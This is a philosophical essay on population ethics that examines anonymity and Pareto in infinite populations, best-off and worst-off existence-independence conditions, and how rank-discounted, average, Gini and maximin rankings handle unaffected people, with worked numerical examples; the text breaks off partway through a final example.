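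Anyone who defends both halves of the Suppes-Sen principle can't consistently reject the Person-Affecting Restriction when arguing for anonymity and then rely on it against egalitarians. But they don't need the restriction to defend Pareto, which requires only that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The restriction is a different claim, that an outcome can't be better unless it is better for someone.

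A strong egalitarian can accept the reply and still insist that inequality matters more than the extra unit. They can still care about welfare. Thornley suggests that any satisfactory theory must always count it as an improvement to make everyone better off and perfectly equal. The strong egalitarian formula meets this condition, since it ranks (3, 3) above (1, 2). But a strong egalitarian can't explain to the person who lost a unit what the loss was for. Prioritarians avoid this difficulty because they don't think the gap itself is bad, so they don't think (1, 1) is better than (1, 2) in any respect.

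### Why the populations must be finite

For finite populations, anonymity and same-number Pareto never conflict. Rearranging a finite list of welfare levels leaves its total unchanged, but making someone better off and nobody worse off raises the total, so no rearrangement can be a Pareto improvement.

This argument fails for infinite populations. Suppose there is one person for each integer, and everyone from 0 upwards has welfare 1 while everyone below 0 has welfare 0. If each person instead gets the welfare of the person one place below, person 0's welfare drops from 1 to 0 and everyone else's stays the same. By Pareto, the new population is worse. But we have only rearranged the welfare levels, so by anonymity it is equally good.

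We might keep Pareto and apply anonymity only to rearrangements that move finitely many people, a condition economists call Finite Anonymity. The example then fails, because its shift moves everybody. Some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both conditions, but Goodman and Lederman note that nobody can describe one explicitly, and that with enough different welfare levels, none can be represented by real numbers.

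Finite Anonymity also lets a ranking depend on the order in which we list people. The "catching up" rule counts one population as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its running total is at least as high. The running totals for (1, 0, 1, 0, …) are 1, 1, 2, 2, …, and those for (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are 0, 1, 1, 2, …, so the first population counts as better. If we swap each odd-numbered person with the next person in both lists, the second counts as better. That is hard to defend when the list follows no natural order, and even an order in time seems irrelevant to how good the lives are.

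Goodman and Lederman therefore replace anonymity with Permutation Invariance, which requires only that any relabelling leave the rankings between populations unchanged. In the example with the integers, this lets us follow Pareto and call the shifted population worse. But we must then give up completeness, as they show with an argument from Askell's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018).

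Suppose there are infinitely many people, each with welfare 0 or 1. In world A exactly the even-numbered people have 1, and in world B exactly the odd-numbered people do. Swapping the two groups turns each world into the other, so neither can be better. Suppose they were equally good. World A⁻ is like A, except that one of the even-numbered people has 0. A is better than A⁻ by Pareto, so B would also be better than A⁻. But we can also turn B and A⁻ into each other by swapping the odd-numbered people with the even-numbered people who have 1 in A⁻, since there are infinitely many of each. So B can't be better than A⁻, and A and B must be unranked.

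Goodman and Lederman examine how far such gaps have to extend in worlds with infinitely many people but only finitely many different welfare levels in each. They add a condition called Quasi-Independence, which says that if one world is at least as good as another, this must remain true when we average each person's welfare in both with that person's welfare in a third world, using the same weights. They prove that one ranking makes every comparison that any ranking satisfying the three conditions can make. It adds up the differences in welfare, person by person, and ranks two worlds only if the order of addition doesn't matter. On this ranking, the shifted population is worse by exactly 1, while A and B stay unranked. Egalitarians have a reason to reject Quasi-Independence, since it leads to ranking worlds by total welfare whenever they differ for only finitely many people.

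Askell also keeps Pareto and concludes that most infinite worlds are incomparable. This may apply to our world, because current cosmology leaves open that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people. Pareto has further problems in infinite worlds. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, explore a conflict between a Pareto principle and the principle that an option is better if it is sure to turn out better. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

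The opposite repair is to keep anonymity for every rearrangement and weaken Pareto. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a change to count as an improvement only when nobody is worse off and all but finitely many people are better off. The shift harms only person 0, so the two populations can be equally good. If the possible welfare levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their formula ranks the population with fewer people at the lowest level higher, and ties are broken by the next level up. But they prove that no such formula exists if the possible levels include a set ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member. The real numbers include such a set, so this repair fails if lifetime welfare can be any real number.

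## Adding a person who is best off or worst off

The two existence-independence conditions concern what happens to a comparison when we add the same person to both populations.

### The exact conditions

Asheim and Zuber state the conditions as follows, where z is the welfare of the added person.

- Existence independence of the best off: for any populations x and y of the same size, and any z at least as high as every welfare level in both, (x, z) ≽ (y, z) if and only if x ≽ y.
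- Existence independence of the worst off: for any populations x and y, and any z at most as high as every welfare level in both, (x, z) ≽ (y, z) if and only if x ≽ y.

Because the conditions say "if and only if", they cover removing a person as well as adding one. For example, to compare (2, 5, 6, 30) with (2, 4, 8, 30), we can drop the person at 30, who is best off in both, and the person at 2, who is worst off in both, and compare (5, 6) with (4, 8) instead. We can also add people one after another, so adding the same group to both populations doesn't change which is better if all its members are better off than everyone else, or all are worse off.

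Only the best-off condition is limited to populations of equal size, although the two conditions look symmetric. A footnote in Pivato's *Rank-additive population axiology* (2018) describes both as comparing populations of different sizes, which is true only of the worst-off condition, but Pivato describes the difference correctly elsewhere in that paper. Asheim and Zuber's article limits the best-off condition to equal sizes, both in the formula and in the sentence that introduces it, and so does their 2012 working paper.

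Without the limit, rank-discounted utilitarianism would fail the best-off condition. With β = 0.9 and untransformed welfare, (6, 6) is better than (10), by 10.26 to 9. Now add a person at 20 to both. This person is at rank 2 in (10, 20) and contributes 16.2, but is at rank 3 in (6, 6, 20) and contributes 14.58. The ranking reverses, because (10, 20) now has a value of 25.2 and (6, 6, 20) has a value of 24.84. Adding a worst-off person can't reverse a ranking. That person is at rank 1 on both sides and contributes the same amount to each, while everyone else moves up one rank, which multiplies both of the old values by 0.9.

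The difference in scope therefore comes from counting ranks from the bottom. Pivato describes a theory that counts from the top, which Theodore Sider published in 1991 under the name "geometrism". For lives worth living, it gives the best-off person a weight of β, the next person β², and so on. With β = 0.5, (6, 6) is better than (8), by 4.5 to 4. If we add a person at 10 to both, (10, 6, 6) is still better than (10, 8), by 7.25 to 7. But if we instead add a person at 6, the ranking reverses, and (8, 6) is better than (6, 6, 6), by 5.5 to 5.25. So geometrism can satisfy a best-off condition for populations of any size, but a worst-off condition only for populations of equal size. Sider offered it only as a counterexample to a conjectured impossibility result, and he knew that it favours inequality. Someone who finds geometrism absurd has a reason to count from the bottom, but that reason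 is concern for the worse off, not the idea that unaffected people are irrelevant.

### Why only the top and the bottom?

Both conditions rest on the idea that if a person will exist and be equally well off whatever we choose, it would be odd if their existence determined which choice was better. This idea doesn't depend on the person's rank, so by itself it supports full existence independence, which covers people at every welfare level. Asheim and Zuber apply it only to a person who is best off or worst off, because a person added anywhere else can rank between people whose interests conflict.

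In *Justifying Social Discounting*, Zuber and Asheim (2010) give an example with infinitely many generations. They suggest that one might accept that (1, 4, 5, 5, 5, …) is better than (2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …) but not that (1, 4, 2, 2, 2, …) is better than (2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …). In both cases one generation loses 1 and another gains 2. In the first case the generation that gains is still worse off than every other generation except the one that loses, whereas in the second it becomes the best off, at the expense of the worst off.

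We can reproduce the pattern with two or three people, using rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.6 and untransformed welfare.

| Who else exists | One person at 1 and one at 4 | Two people at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| A person at 5 | 3.12 | 3.00 |
| A person at 2 | 2.18 | 2.35 |

The person at 5 is above everyone else and adds 1.08 to both values, so the difference stays at 0.12. Adding the person at 2 moves the person at 4 from rank 2 to rank 3, where their welfare contributes 0.86 instead of 1.44, and this is enough to reverse the ranking. The best-off condition rules out a reversal when we add the person at 5. Neither condition applies when we add the person at 2, who is between the two people in (1, 4).

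### From streams of generations to populations

Zuber and Asheim adapted their conditions from Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived time-discounted utilitarianism from axioms about infinite streams of generations. Under one of these axioms, stationarity, putting the same generation in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking. Under another, how a conflict between the first two generations is resolved doesn't depend on how well off the later ones are.

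Zuber and Asheim kept these axioms but applied them only to streams in which no generation is worse off than the one before. The first generation in such a stream is also the worst off, so stationarity becomes a condition about adding a worst-off generation. Asheim and Zuber's worst-off condition comes directly from this one. Zuber and Asheim then used anonymity to extend the ranking to streams whose generations can be sorted from worst off to best off, whatever order they come in.

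The best-off condition comes from the axiom about the first two generations, but resembles it less closely. That axiom lets us change how well off the later generations are, while the best-off condition lets us add or remove someone. In an infinite stream sorted from worst off to best off, there is no last place where we could add a best-off generation. The question of whether it matters that a best-off person exists, as opposed to how well off they are, arises only for finite populations.

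The idea had already come up in a different form in research on income inequality. *The Gini Coefficient and Personal Inequality Measurement* (Davies 2016) describes the Gini coefficient, the best-known measure of inequality, as based on the sum of the income differences between all pairs of people. The corresponding way to rank populations multiplies the best-off person's welfare by 1, the next person's by 3, the next by 5, and so on down to the worst off, and then divides the sum by the total of the weights. For n people, the weighted sum equals n times total welfare minus a penalty, which is the sum of the welfare gaps between all pairs of people.

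*A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality* (Donaldson and Weymark 1980) placed this ranking in a larger family. The person at place r from the top gets a weight of r^δ − (r − 1)^δ, where δ is at least 1. With δ = 1, all the weights are equal and the ranking is average utilitarianism. With δ = 2, the weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on. As δ grows, the worst-off person's share of the total weight approaches 1, and the ranking approaches maximin.

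Walter Bossert's *An axiomatization of the single-series Ginis* (1990) covers an even wider family, which allows any fixed series of weights, provided that we count from the top and use the same series for every population size. On such a ranking, if we give each of the k best-off people the weighted average of their welfare levels, the value of the population stays the same. Bossert characterized the family using a property of this kind, which concerns the aggregation of high-income groups.

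For populations of equal size, rank-discounted utilitarianism with untransformed welfare also belongs to Bossert's family. With β = 0.5, for example, the weights from the best off person down are proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The best-off condition allows these weights because each is twice the one before it, but it rules out the Gini weights 1, 3, 5, 7, where the ratio keeps changing.

### Pivato's two conditions

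Pivato restates the conditions symmetrically, as top-independence and bottom-independence. Top-independence is the same as Asheim and Zuber's best-off condition, and bottom-independence is their worst-off condition, but only for populations of equal size.

Each condition fits one way of adding up welfare. Suppose we sort the population by welfare, give each place its own increasing function, apply it to the welfare of the person in that place, and add the results. If we number the places from the worst off upwards, a new best-off person takes a new place at the end and everyone else keeps their place, so the theory satisfies Top-independence. Pivato calls such theories ascending rank-additive. If we number the places from the best off downwards, everyone else keeps their place when we add a new worst-off person, so the theory satisfies Bottom-independence. These theories are called descending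 rank-additive. Pivato derives the two families from nearly the same axioms, using Top-independence for the ascending family and Bottom-independence for the descending one.

A theory can satisfy either condition without the other. Suppose the weights, starting from the worst off, are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. These weights satisfy Top-independence but violate Bottom-independence. For example, (4, 4) is better than (0, 11), by 6 to 5.5, but when we add a person at 0 to both, (0, 0, 11) is better than (0, 4, 4), by 3⅔ to 3⅓. Adding this person changes the other two people's weights from 1 and ½ to ½ and ⅓, so the poorer one counts for one and a half times as much as the richer one, instead of twice as much. The Gini weights satisfy Bottom-independence but violate Top-independence.

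A theory that multiplies welfare by rank weights satisfies both conditions only if the ratio of each weight to the next is the same. Rank-discounted utilitarianism has this feature, and so does total utilitarianism, where the ratio is 1.

### Which theories pass

| Theory | Best off added, equal sizes | Worst off added, equal sizes | Worst off added, different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, prioritarian and critical-level utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes |
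| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leximin, in both versions | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Average utilitarianism | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Gini ranking | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Maximin | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Number-dampened utilitarianism behaves like average utilitarianism unless f(n) is proportional to n, in which case it is total utilitarianism.

### Average utilitarianism and the size of the crowd

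When two populations are the same size, adding the same person to both changes both totals by the same amount, and we then divide both by the same number. The ranking by averages therefore can't change, however well or badly off the added person is.

Adding a worst-off person can reverse a ranking by average when the populations differ in size. One person at 10 has a higher average than nine people at 9. If we add a person at 0 to both, the averages become 5 and 8.1, so the larger population now ranks higher. The newcomer lowers the average by 5 in the small population but by only 0.9 in the large one. A newcomer at 7.75 would make the two averages equal, so adding anyone below that level reverses the ranking, while adding someone between 7.75 and 9 does not.

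An averagist can deny that the two additions are the same. A randomly chosen member has a one in two chance of having the life at 0 in the first population and a one in ten chance in the second. It would be strange if this difference didn't matter to someone who judges populations by the prospects of a randomly chosen member.

But nobody faces this gamble. The person at 0 has that life in either population, and the choice is whether to add one person at 10 or nine people at 9. Talk of a random member also assumes that the member is certain to exist, although at least eight of the nine people at 9 would not exist in the smaller population. An averagist who says we should care about the average because it measures people's prospects has to explain why the prospects of these eight don't include the chance of never existing.

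The averagist does better to accept the conditions for equal sizes and reject only the extension to different ones. Average utilitarianism satisfies both of Pivato's conditions, after all, so Pivato needs another axiom, Tradeoff consistency, to exclude it. This is roughly the principle that if two improvements are equally valuable within a single population, then making one of them in the first of two equally good populations and the other in the second leaves those populations equally good. Averagists think that raising the 5 to 6 in (5, 7) is as valuable as raising the 7 to 8, and that (5) and (3, 7) are equally good. But if we make the first improvement in (5) and the second in (3, 7), the averages become 6 and 5.5.

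An averagist will say that the improvement in (3, 7) is worth less because it is averaged over two people. This is consistent, but it assumes that the value of a change to one person's life depends on how many other people there are. The worst-off condition calls that claim into question, and the reply gives no new reason to accept it.

### The Gini ranking and the newcomer at the top

The Gini ranking gives two people weights of 3 and 1, starting from the worst off, and gives three people weights of 5, 3 and 1. When we compare populations of the same size, we don't need to divide by the total of the weights. The population (1, 1.5) then has a value of 4.5 and (0, 4) has a value of 4, so the first is better. If we add a person at 10 to both, the values become 5 + 4.5 + 10 = 19.5 for (1, 1.5, 10) and 0 + 12 + 10 = 22 for (0, 4, 10), so the second is better.

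Before the addition, the worst-off person has three times the weight of the person above them. Afterwards, they have only five thirds of that person's weight. Adding somebody rich therefore makes it an improvement to take 1 from the poorest person so that the next poorest can have 2.5 more.

Egalitarians can defend this by arguing that, if inequality is a relation between people, a person whose welfare stays the same can still be relevant, because the gaps between them and other people can change. The gaps between the newcomer and the other two add up to 17.5 in (1, 1.5, 10) and to 16 in (0, 4, 10). So the second population has less inequality between the newcomer and the other two, although it has more inequality between those two.

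Zuber and Asheim's own example gives egalitarians a further argument. To justify restricting independence, they say we needn't treat a conflict between the worst off and the second worst off like one between the worst off and the best off. In a population of two, the second worst off is the best off. Someone could therefore think that (2, 2) is better than (1, 4), because the person at 4 gains at the expense of the only other person and ends up best off. They could also think that (1, 4, 5) is better than (2, 2, 5), because the gain then goes to someone in the middle. Both judgements follow from the Gini ranking, which gives (2, 2) a value of 8 and (1, 4) a value of 7, but gives (2, 2, 5) a value of 21 and (1, 4, 5) a value of 22.

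Asheim and Zuber could answer that their example depends on who is between the two people rather than who is above them. In (1, 2, 4), the person at 2 is between the people at 1 and 4, while in (1, 4, 5) nobody is. This answer fits their conditions, but the example doesn't favour either explanation, so it supports the best-off condition less than one might expect.

A better objection to the Gini ranking is that the newcomer's wealth doesn't affect it. (0, 4, z) scores exactly 2.5 higher than (1, 1.5, z) whether z is 4 or 4,000. If the ranking reversed because poorer people are deprived in comparison with the rich, a newcomer at 4,000 should surely make more difference than one at 4, who is no better off than someone already there.

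This follows from an axiom that the Gini ranking satisfies, which Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, credit to Udo Ebert's 1988 work. Under this axiom, the ranking of two equally large populations doesn't depend on the welfare of people who have the same welfare level and rank in both, as long as nobody's rank changes. Gini egalitarians thus hold that the newcomer's existence matters even though the newcomer's welfare doesn't. That is harder to defend than the view that both matter or the view that neither does.

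Living alongside the rich may well make poorer people's lives worse, but egalitarians can't appeal to that here either. If it does, the poorer people's lifetime welfare is lower than the 1 and 1.5, or the 0 and 4, that we assumed, and we have compared the wrong populations.

### Maximin and the person who hides everyone else

Maximin satisfies the best-off condition because adding a person who is best off never changes the lowest welfare level. It violates the worst-off condition, even for populations of the same size. Maximin ranks (100, 100) above (2, 2). But if we add a person at 1 to both, the lowest welfare level is 1 in each, so maximin ranks them as equally good.

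This failure is milder than the other two in that maximin never reverses a ranking when we add someone at the bottom. If x is at least as good as y, then (x, z) is at least as good as (y, z), because the lowest welfare level in both is z. Maximin violates only the other half of the "if and only if". For example, (2, 2, 1) is at least as good as (100, 100, 1), but (2, 2) is not at least as good as (100, 100).

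Maximin is worse in another way, because one unaffected person at the bottom makes everybody else's welfare irrelevant. On average utilitarianism or the Gini ranking, an unaffected person can change which of two populations is better, but the affected people's welfare still counts. A defender of maximin can say that nobody better off has a claim while somebody is at 1, but this seems plausible only if we could help the person at 1. Here we can't, and we are only deciding whether two other people have 100 each or 2 each.

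Leximin avoids the problem by moving on to the next rank after a tie, at the cost of violating continuity.

### Numbers of people or shares of the population

Average utilitarianism, the Gini ranking and maximin all depend on what share of the population has each welfare level, and not on how many people do, which suggests that their failures are not accidents. They therefore satisfy replication invariance. If two equally large populations are equally good, they are still equally good when we replace each person in both with the same number of people at that person's level. In Asheim and Zuber's (2018) example, someone who prefers (1, 1) to (0, 2) should also prefer (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 2, 2), because we have only duplicated each person.

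Rank-discounted utilitarianism violates this condition. With β = 0.6 and untransformed welfare, (1, 4) is better than (2, 2), as before. But if we duplicate everyone, (2, 2, 2, 2) is better than (1, 1, 4, 4), by 2.61 to 2.34. Asheim and Zuber proved in 2014 that if we keep replicating two populations, rank-discounted utilitarianism eventually ranks them as leximin does. A Gini egalitarian can ask why it is worse for a ranking to change when we add one rich person than when we scale both populations up from two people to two million, keeping each distribution of welfare the same.

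Asheim and Zuber reply that any theory that satisfies replication invariance has one of two extreme implications. Either the worst off have absolute priority, as on maximin, or a large enough number of better-off people can always outweigh them, however small the gain to each. The Gini ranking has the second implication. For example, taking 10 units of welfare from the worst-off person and giving 0.1 to each of the others is an improvement on the Gini ranking once the population reaches 202 people. It is never an improvement on rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.9 and untransformed welfare, because the combined weight of the others is always less than nine times the weight of the worst off.

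The reply has its own problem, which *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* emphasizes. If weights shrink by a constant factor from each rank to the next, nearly everyone in a large population counts for almost nothing. Suppose each weight is 1.01 times the next one, which looks like a very mild preference for the worse off. The person at rank 1,001 then has about one 21,000th of the weight of the person at rank 1. With untransformed welfare, giving 1 unit to the worst-off person is better than giving 200 units to everyone ranked after 1,000, even if there are billions of them.

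The paper therefore proposes weights that depend on the size of the population. When the population grows, the weights can spread out, so that the top 99% keep a reasonable share of the total. Such a theory can satisfy Ebert's axiom at every population size. However, spreading out the weights changes the ratio between the two worst-off people's weights when someone joins at the top. As on the Gini ranking, adding a best-off person to both populations will then reverse the order of some pairs.

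If people who weight welfare by rank accept both the best-off condition and Bottom-independence, and want the worse off to count for more, they must let the weight of the better off shrink toward zero in large populations. Prioritarians can accept both conditions without this consequence, since they give every rank the same weight and express their concern for the worse off through the function g. But they can't use ranks to limit how far many small gains outweigh one large loss. Prioritarianism too implies that taking 10 from the worst off is an improvement if enough people who are equally well off each gain 0.1.

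## Why not ignore all unaffected people?

The best-off and worst-off conditions let us ignore an unaffected person only if that person is the best off in both populations or the worst off in both. Full existence independence removes this limit. It requires that, for any populations x, y and v of any sizes, (x, v) ≽ (y, v) if and only if x ≽ y. We can then ignore everyone in v, whatever their welfare. The first two conditions are special cases of this one.

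Blackorby and colleagues distinguish full existence independence from two weaker conditions, which let us ignore how well off unaffected people are but not whether they exist. Under utility independence, the ranking of (x, v) and (y, v), where v is the unaffected group, stays the same if we replace v with any other group of the same size. Same-number independence requires this only when x and y are the same size.

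Total, prioritarian and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy all three independence conditions. If the critical level rises with the number of people who ever live, critical-level utilitarianism still satisfies the two weaker conditions, but not full existence independence. Average utilitarianism satisfies only same-number independence.

Rank-discounted utilitarianism satisfies none of the three, although it satisfies both restricted conditions. A ranking can also satisfy same-number independence but violate both restricted conditions. Suppose we rank pairs of people by total welfare and groups of three by the sum of the square roots of welfare. This satisfies same-number independence for those sizes, but adding a person with welfare 20 or 1 to both (1, 10) and (4, 5) reverses their ranking.

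### A person in the middle

Rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.5 and untransformed welfare gives the people at ranks 1, 2 and 3 weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛.

| Who else exists | Value with (2, 10) | Value with (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| A person at 20 | 6 | 5.75 |
| A person at 1 | 2.25 | 2.125 |
| A person at 4.5 | 3.375 | 3.75 |

In a move from (4, 5) to (2, 10), the poorer person loses 2 and the richer person gains 5. If nobody ranks between them, the poorer person has twice the richer one's weight, so the loss counts as 4 against a gain of 5. If an unaffected person at 4.5 ranks between them, the poorer person has four times the richer one's weight, so the loss counts as 8 against the same gain of 5.

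The ranking reverses whenever the newcomer's welfare is between 2.5 and 8. It also reverses if the welfare of someone who exists anyway is 4.5 instead of 20, so the theory violates same-number independence too.

### Egyptians, Euclid and a lost colony

The case for full independence began as an objection to average utilitarianism. Whether having a child raises average welfare depends on how well off everyone else was, including the ancient Egyptians, but their welfare seems irrelevant to whether a couple should have a baby. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit the objection to Jeff McMahan (1981) and the Egyptian example to Parfit (1984).

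Blackorby and colleagues develop another of Parfit's examples. A single parent has a disabled child, and can spend some resources on helping that child or on having a second one. In the first case, the parent has welfare 6 and the child 5. In the second, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

If Euclid's welfare was 4, helping the first child gives the higher average, 5 rather than 4. If it was −10, having the second child gives the higher average, ½ rather than ⅓. The averages are equal if Euclid's welfare was −8, so an averagist parent would have to find out whether his life was worse than that.

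Rank-discounted utilitarianism can have the same problem. With β = 0.95 and untransformed welfare, having the second child is better if Euclid never existed (10.56 versus 10.17), but helping the first child is better if he lived at welfare 10 (18.74 versus 18.70). Euclid is the best-off person in both populations, but the best-off condition doesn't apply because the populations differ in size.

The argument from Euclid to full existence independence needs three steps. The first is that Euclid's welfare is irrelevant to the parent's choice, the second is that his existence is also irrelevant, and the third is that the same holds for every other unaffected person. The first step is hard to deny, and it already counts against both average and rank-discounted utilitarianism.

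Blackorby and colleagues acknowledge a possible exception to the second step. Someone might think that the total number of people who ever live matters, and Euclid adds one to it. To test this view, they imagine a group of humans who leave Earth and, generations later, settle on a distant planet. The colonists have lost all contact with Earth, and neither group can affect the other. If utility independence holds but existence independence doesn't, the colonists may need to know how many people live on Earth before they can settle a question about their own future. Blackorby and colleagues find this unacceptable. They add that full independence is convenient, since we know little about the long dead, but convenience is a reason to hope that the principle is true and not evidence for it.

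If it makes no difference when people live, we can't stop before the third step by ignoring only the dead. We could move any unaffected people to the distant past without changing the ranking, and then ignore them there. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1995), in *Intertemporal population ethics*, use a condition of this kind, independence of the utilities of the dead, to characterize critical-level utilitarianism with transformed welfare.

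### When other people's welfare is relevant

The third step is the most controversial, and Tarsney, Geruso and Spears don't think the example of the Egyptians establishes it. Suppose inequality is bad between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Parents might then have a reason not to create a child whose life would be slightly good but much worse than the neighbours' lives, so the neighbours would be relevant even though the choice doesn't affect them. One can disagree with this, but it isn't absurd in the way that taking the Egyptians into account is.

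This exception doesn't help rank-discounting, which treats the wrong people as relevant. Adding a person at 4.5 reverses the ranking of (2, 10) and (4, 5), even if that person lived in ancient Egypt, but adding a neighbour at 20 doesn't change it.

A defender of rank-discounting could hold that someone's good counts for more simply because other people are better off, even people with no connection to them. The idea of priority for the worse off doesn't rule this out. The legal scholar Matthew Adler points out that the principle favouring transfers from better-off to worse-off people neither implies separability, the idea behind full independence, nor follows from it. Prioritarians typically accept both. Whether they should is still debated, and *Pigou-Dalton and Separability* (2026) is devoted to the question. But if rank matters among all people who ever live, the Egyptians' wellbeing becomes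 relevant again.

Kalle Grill's Sum of Averages View, proposed in 2023, compares people only with their contemporaries. It takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in a period, such as a year, and adds up these averages. On this view, the Egyptians have no bearing on whether we should have children now. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the Egyptians would still have a bearing on whether an ancient Mesoamerican should have had children, although she couldn't have known that they existed. If other species count, it might even be reasonable to delay conception to avoid a year when cicadas hatch in huge numbers. Relativity also implies that whether people in distant galaxies count as contemporaries can depend on how fast the observer is moving.

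The theory can also rank an outcome as better when it is worse for everyone.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | Jo at 21, Kim at 31 | Ian at 11 | 26 + 11 = 37 |
| Outcome B | Kim at 30 | Ian at 10, Jo at 20 | 30 + 15 = 45 |

Everyone loses 1 in the move from A to B, but Jo's later birth raises both averages.

Counting ranks separately within each community leads to the same trouble. With β = 0.5, two people at 10 and 20 in one community have a total value of 10. If they instead live in separate communities at 9 and 19, each has rank 1 and the total value is 14, although both are worse off. Tarsney and colleagues also doubt that we could divide people into such groups. You may have a morally significant relationship with someone who has one with a third person, and so on back to an ancient Egyptian, without having one with the Egyptian.

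### What full independence costs

Another reason to reject full independence is that it makes the familiar problems of population ethics harder to avoid. Blackorby and colleagues prove that if a theory satisfies their four basic axioms (strong Pareto, continuity, anonymity and the existence of critical levels) and utility independence, and has no negative critical levels, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion or the Sadistic Conclusion. Full independence implies utility independence, so this result also applies to theories that satisfy full independence.

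Sakamoto constructs a ranking that avoids both conclusions by giving up independence. It ranks populations by the sum of two numbers. The first is an increasing function of total (possibly transformed) welfare, with an upper bound. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which becomes zero if anyone's welfare is zero or negative.

Suppose the first number is t/(1 + |t|), where t is total welfare. Then (9, 9) is better than (1, 80), by about 9.95 to 9.93. If we add a person at 0 to both, both geometric means become 0 and (1, 80) is better, by 0.99 to 0.95. The unaffected person is at the bottom of both populations, so this ranking violates even the worst-off condition. The two conclusions are therefore avoidable, but this doesn't explain why adding one neutral life should reverse the ranking of two outcomes for other people.

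### An argument from dominance under risk

In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber argue for independence without assuming that unaffected people are irrelevant. They use two principles about lotteries with equally likely states. One is Social Statewise Dominance, under which one lottery is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some state.

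The second principle, Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals, compares two lotteries, A and B, that contain the same people as each other in each state. Anyone who might not exist must have the same welfare level whenever they exist, in both lotteries. Suppose we can reorder the states of A, in the same way for everybody, so that each person who is sure to exist is at least as well off in every state as under B. Then A is at least as good as B, and it is better if some such person is better off in some state after the reordering.

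Their example involves Ann, who might not exist, and Bob, who is sure to.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann at 1, Bob at 1 | Bob at 7 |
| Lottery 2 | Ann at 1, Bob at 9 | Bob at 1 |

Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under Lottery 1, and an even chance of 1 or 9 under Lottery 2. Ann has the same prospects under both. Lottery 2 is therefore better by the second principle. But Lottery 1 has higher expected average welfare (4 rather than 3) and higher expected welfare for the worst off (4 rather than 1).

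Gustafsson and colleagues write that expected rank-discounted utilitarianism also favours Lottery 1. With untransformed welfare, this is true only if β is below ¾. But we can create the same conflict for any β below 1 by raising Bob's 7 close enough to 9.

Their derivation of independence is more general, and we can follow it using the earlier populations. Cat is the person at 4.5, who exists only if the coin lands heads.

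| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 3 | Ann at 4, Bob at 5, Cat at 4.5 | Ann at 2, Bob at 10 |
| Lottery 4 | Ann at 2, Bob at 10, Cat at 4.5 | Ann at 4, Bob at 5 |

According to rank-discounted utilitarianism with β = 0.5, Lottery 3 has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so it is better by Social Statewise Dominance. But under both lotteries, Ann has an even chance of 2 or 4, Bob has an even chance of 5 or 10, and Cat has the same prospects. Swapping heads and tails for Ann and Bob turns one lottery into the other, so by the second principle the lotteries are equally good. Any ranking that reverses when we add an unaffected person to two equally large populations leads to the same kind of contradiction.

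Gustafsson and colleagues' derivation of full existence independence covers only populations of the same size, because their second principle requires the same people to exist in each state of both lotteries. They conclude that full existence independence follows for populations of any size, but there is a counterexample. Suppose we rank lotteries by expected total welfare, subtracting 5 in any state where three or more people exist. This ranking satisfies both principles and the paper's other axioms. Yet on this ranking (6, 6) is better than (10), by 12 to 10, while (3, 10) is better than (3, 6, 6), by 13 to 10. The argument therefore counts against rank-discounting, but it does not rule out critical levels that depend on the number of people.

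An egalitarian can reject the second principle, because it ignores whether one person's good luck coincides with another's existence. Under Lottery 1, Bob does well only when Ann doesn't exist, so nobody is ever worse off than anyone else. The second principle still allows egalitarians to prefer that two people win or lose together, since it requires the same reordering of states for everyone. To reject the principle in Ann and Bob's case, an egalitarian has to make Bob's prospects worse for the sake of equality with Ann, who gains nothing.

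### Living with an unknown past

Pivato accepts that rank-based theories violate full independence. He also thinks they are hard to apply, because we can't assign anyone a rank until we know how well off everyone else is, including people we know nothing about. He considers five responses.

| Whom to count | Pivato's objection |
|---|---|
| Only people whom our decisions affect | We can't predict who they will be. If the lost colony regains contact with Earth, everyone's rank changes. |
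| Only present and future people | People drop out of the count when they die, so one outcome might be better than another until David Bowie's death and worse afterwards. |
| Only people whose welfare we know or can predict | An archaeological discovery about the Achaemenid Empire could change which policy is best today. |
| Only people living after a fixed date | The date is arbitrary, and we still don't know how well off people in the far future will be. |
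| Everyone, with probabilities for the welfare of unknown people | We have to choose the probabilities. |

The first response can make two separately sensible decisions look bad together. With β = 0.5 again, suppose the colonists choose (2, 10) over (4, 5), while the only person on Earth chooses to be at 4.6 instead of 4.5. Each choice is an improvement if we count only the group making it. Together, they produce (2, 4.6, 10), which has a value of 3.4 when we count everyone. The opposite choices would have produced (4, 4.5, 5), with a value of 3.75.

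Tarsney and Thomas give a stronger objection to ignoring the past. They imagine two planners who both want to maximize the average welfare of people living from now on. The first creates either a person at 0, who will die before the second planner chooses, or a person at −1, who will live later. The second then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

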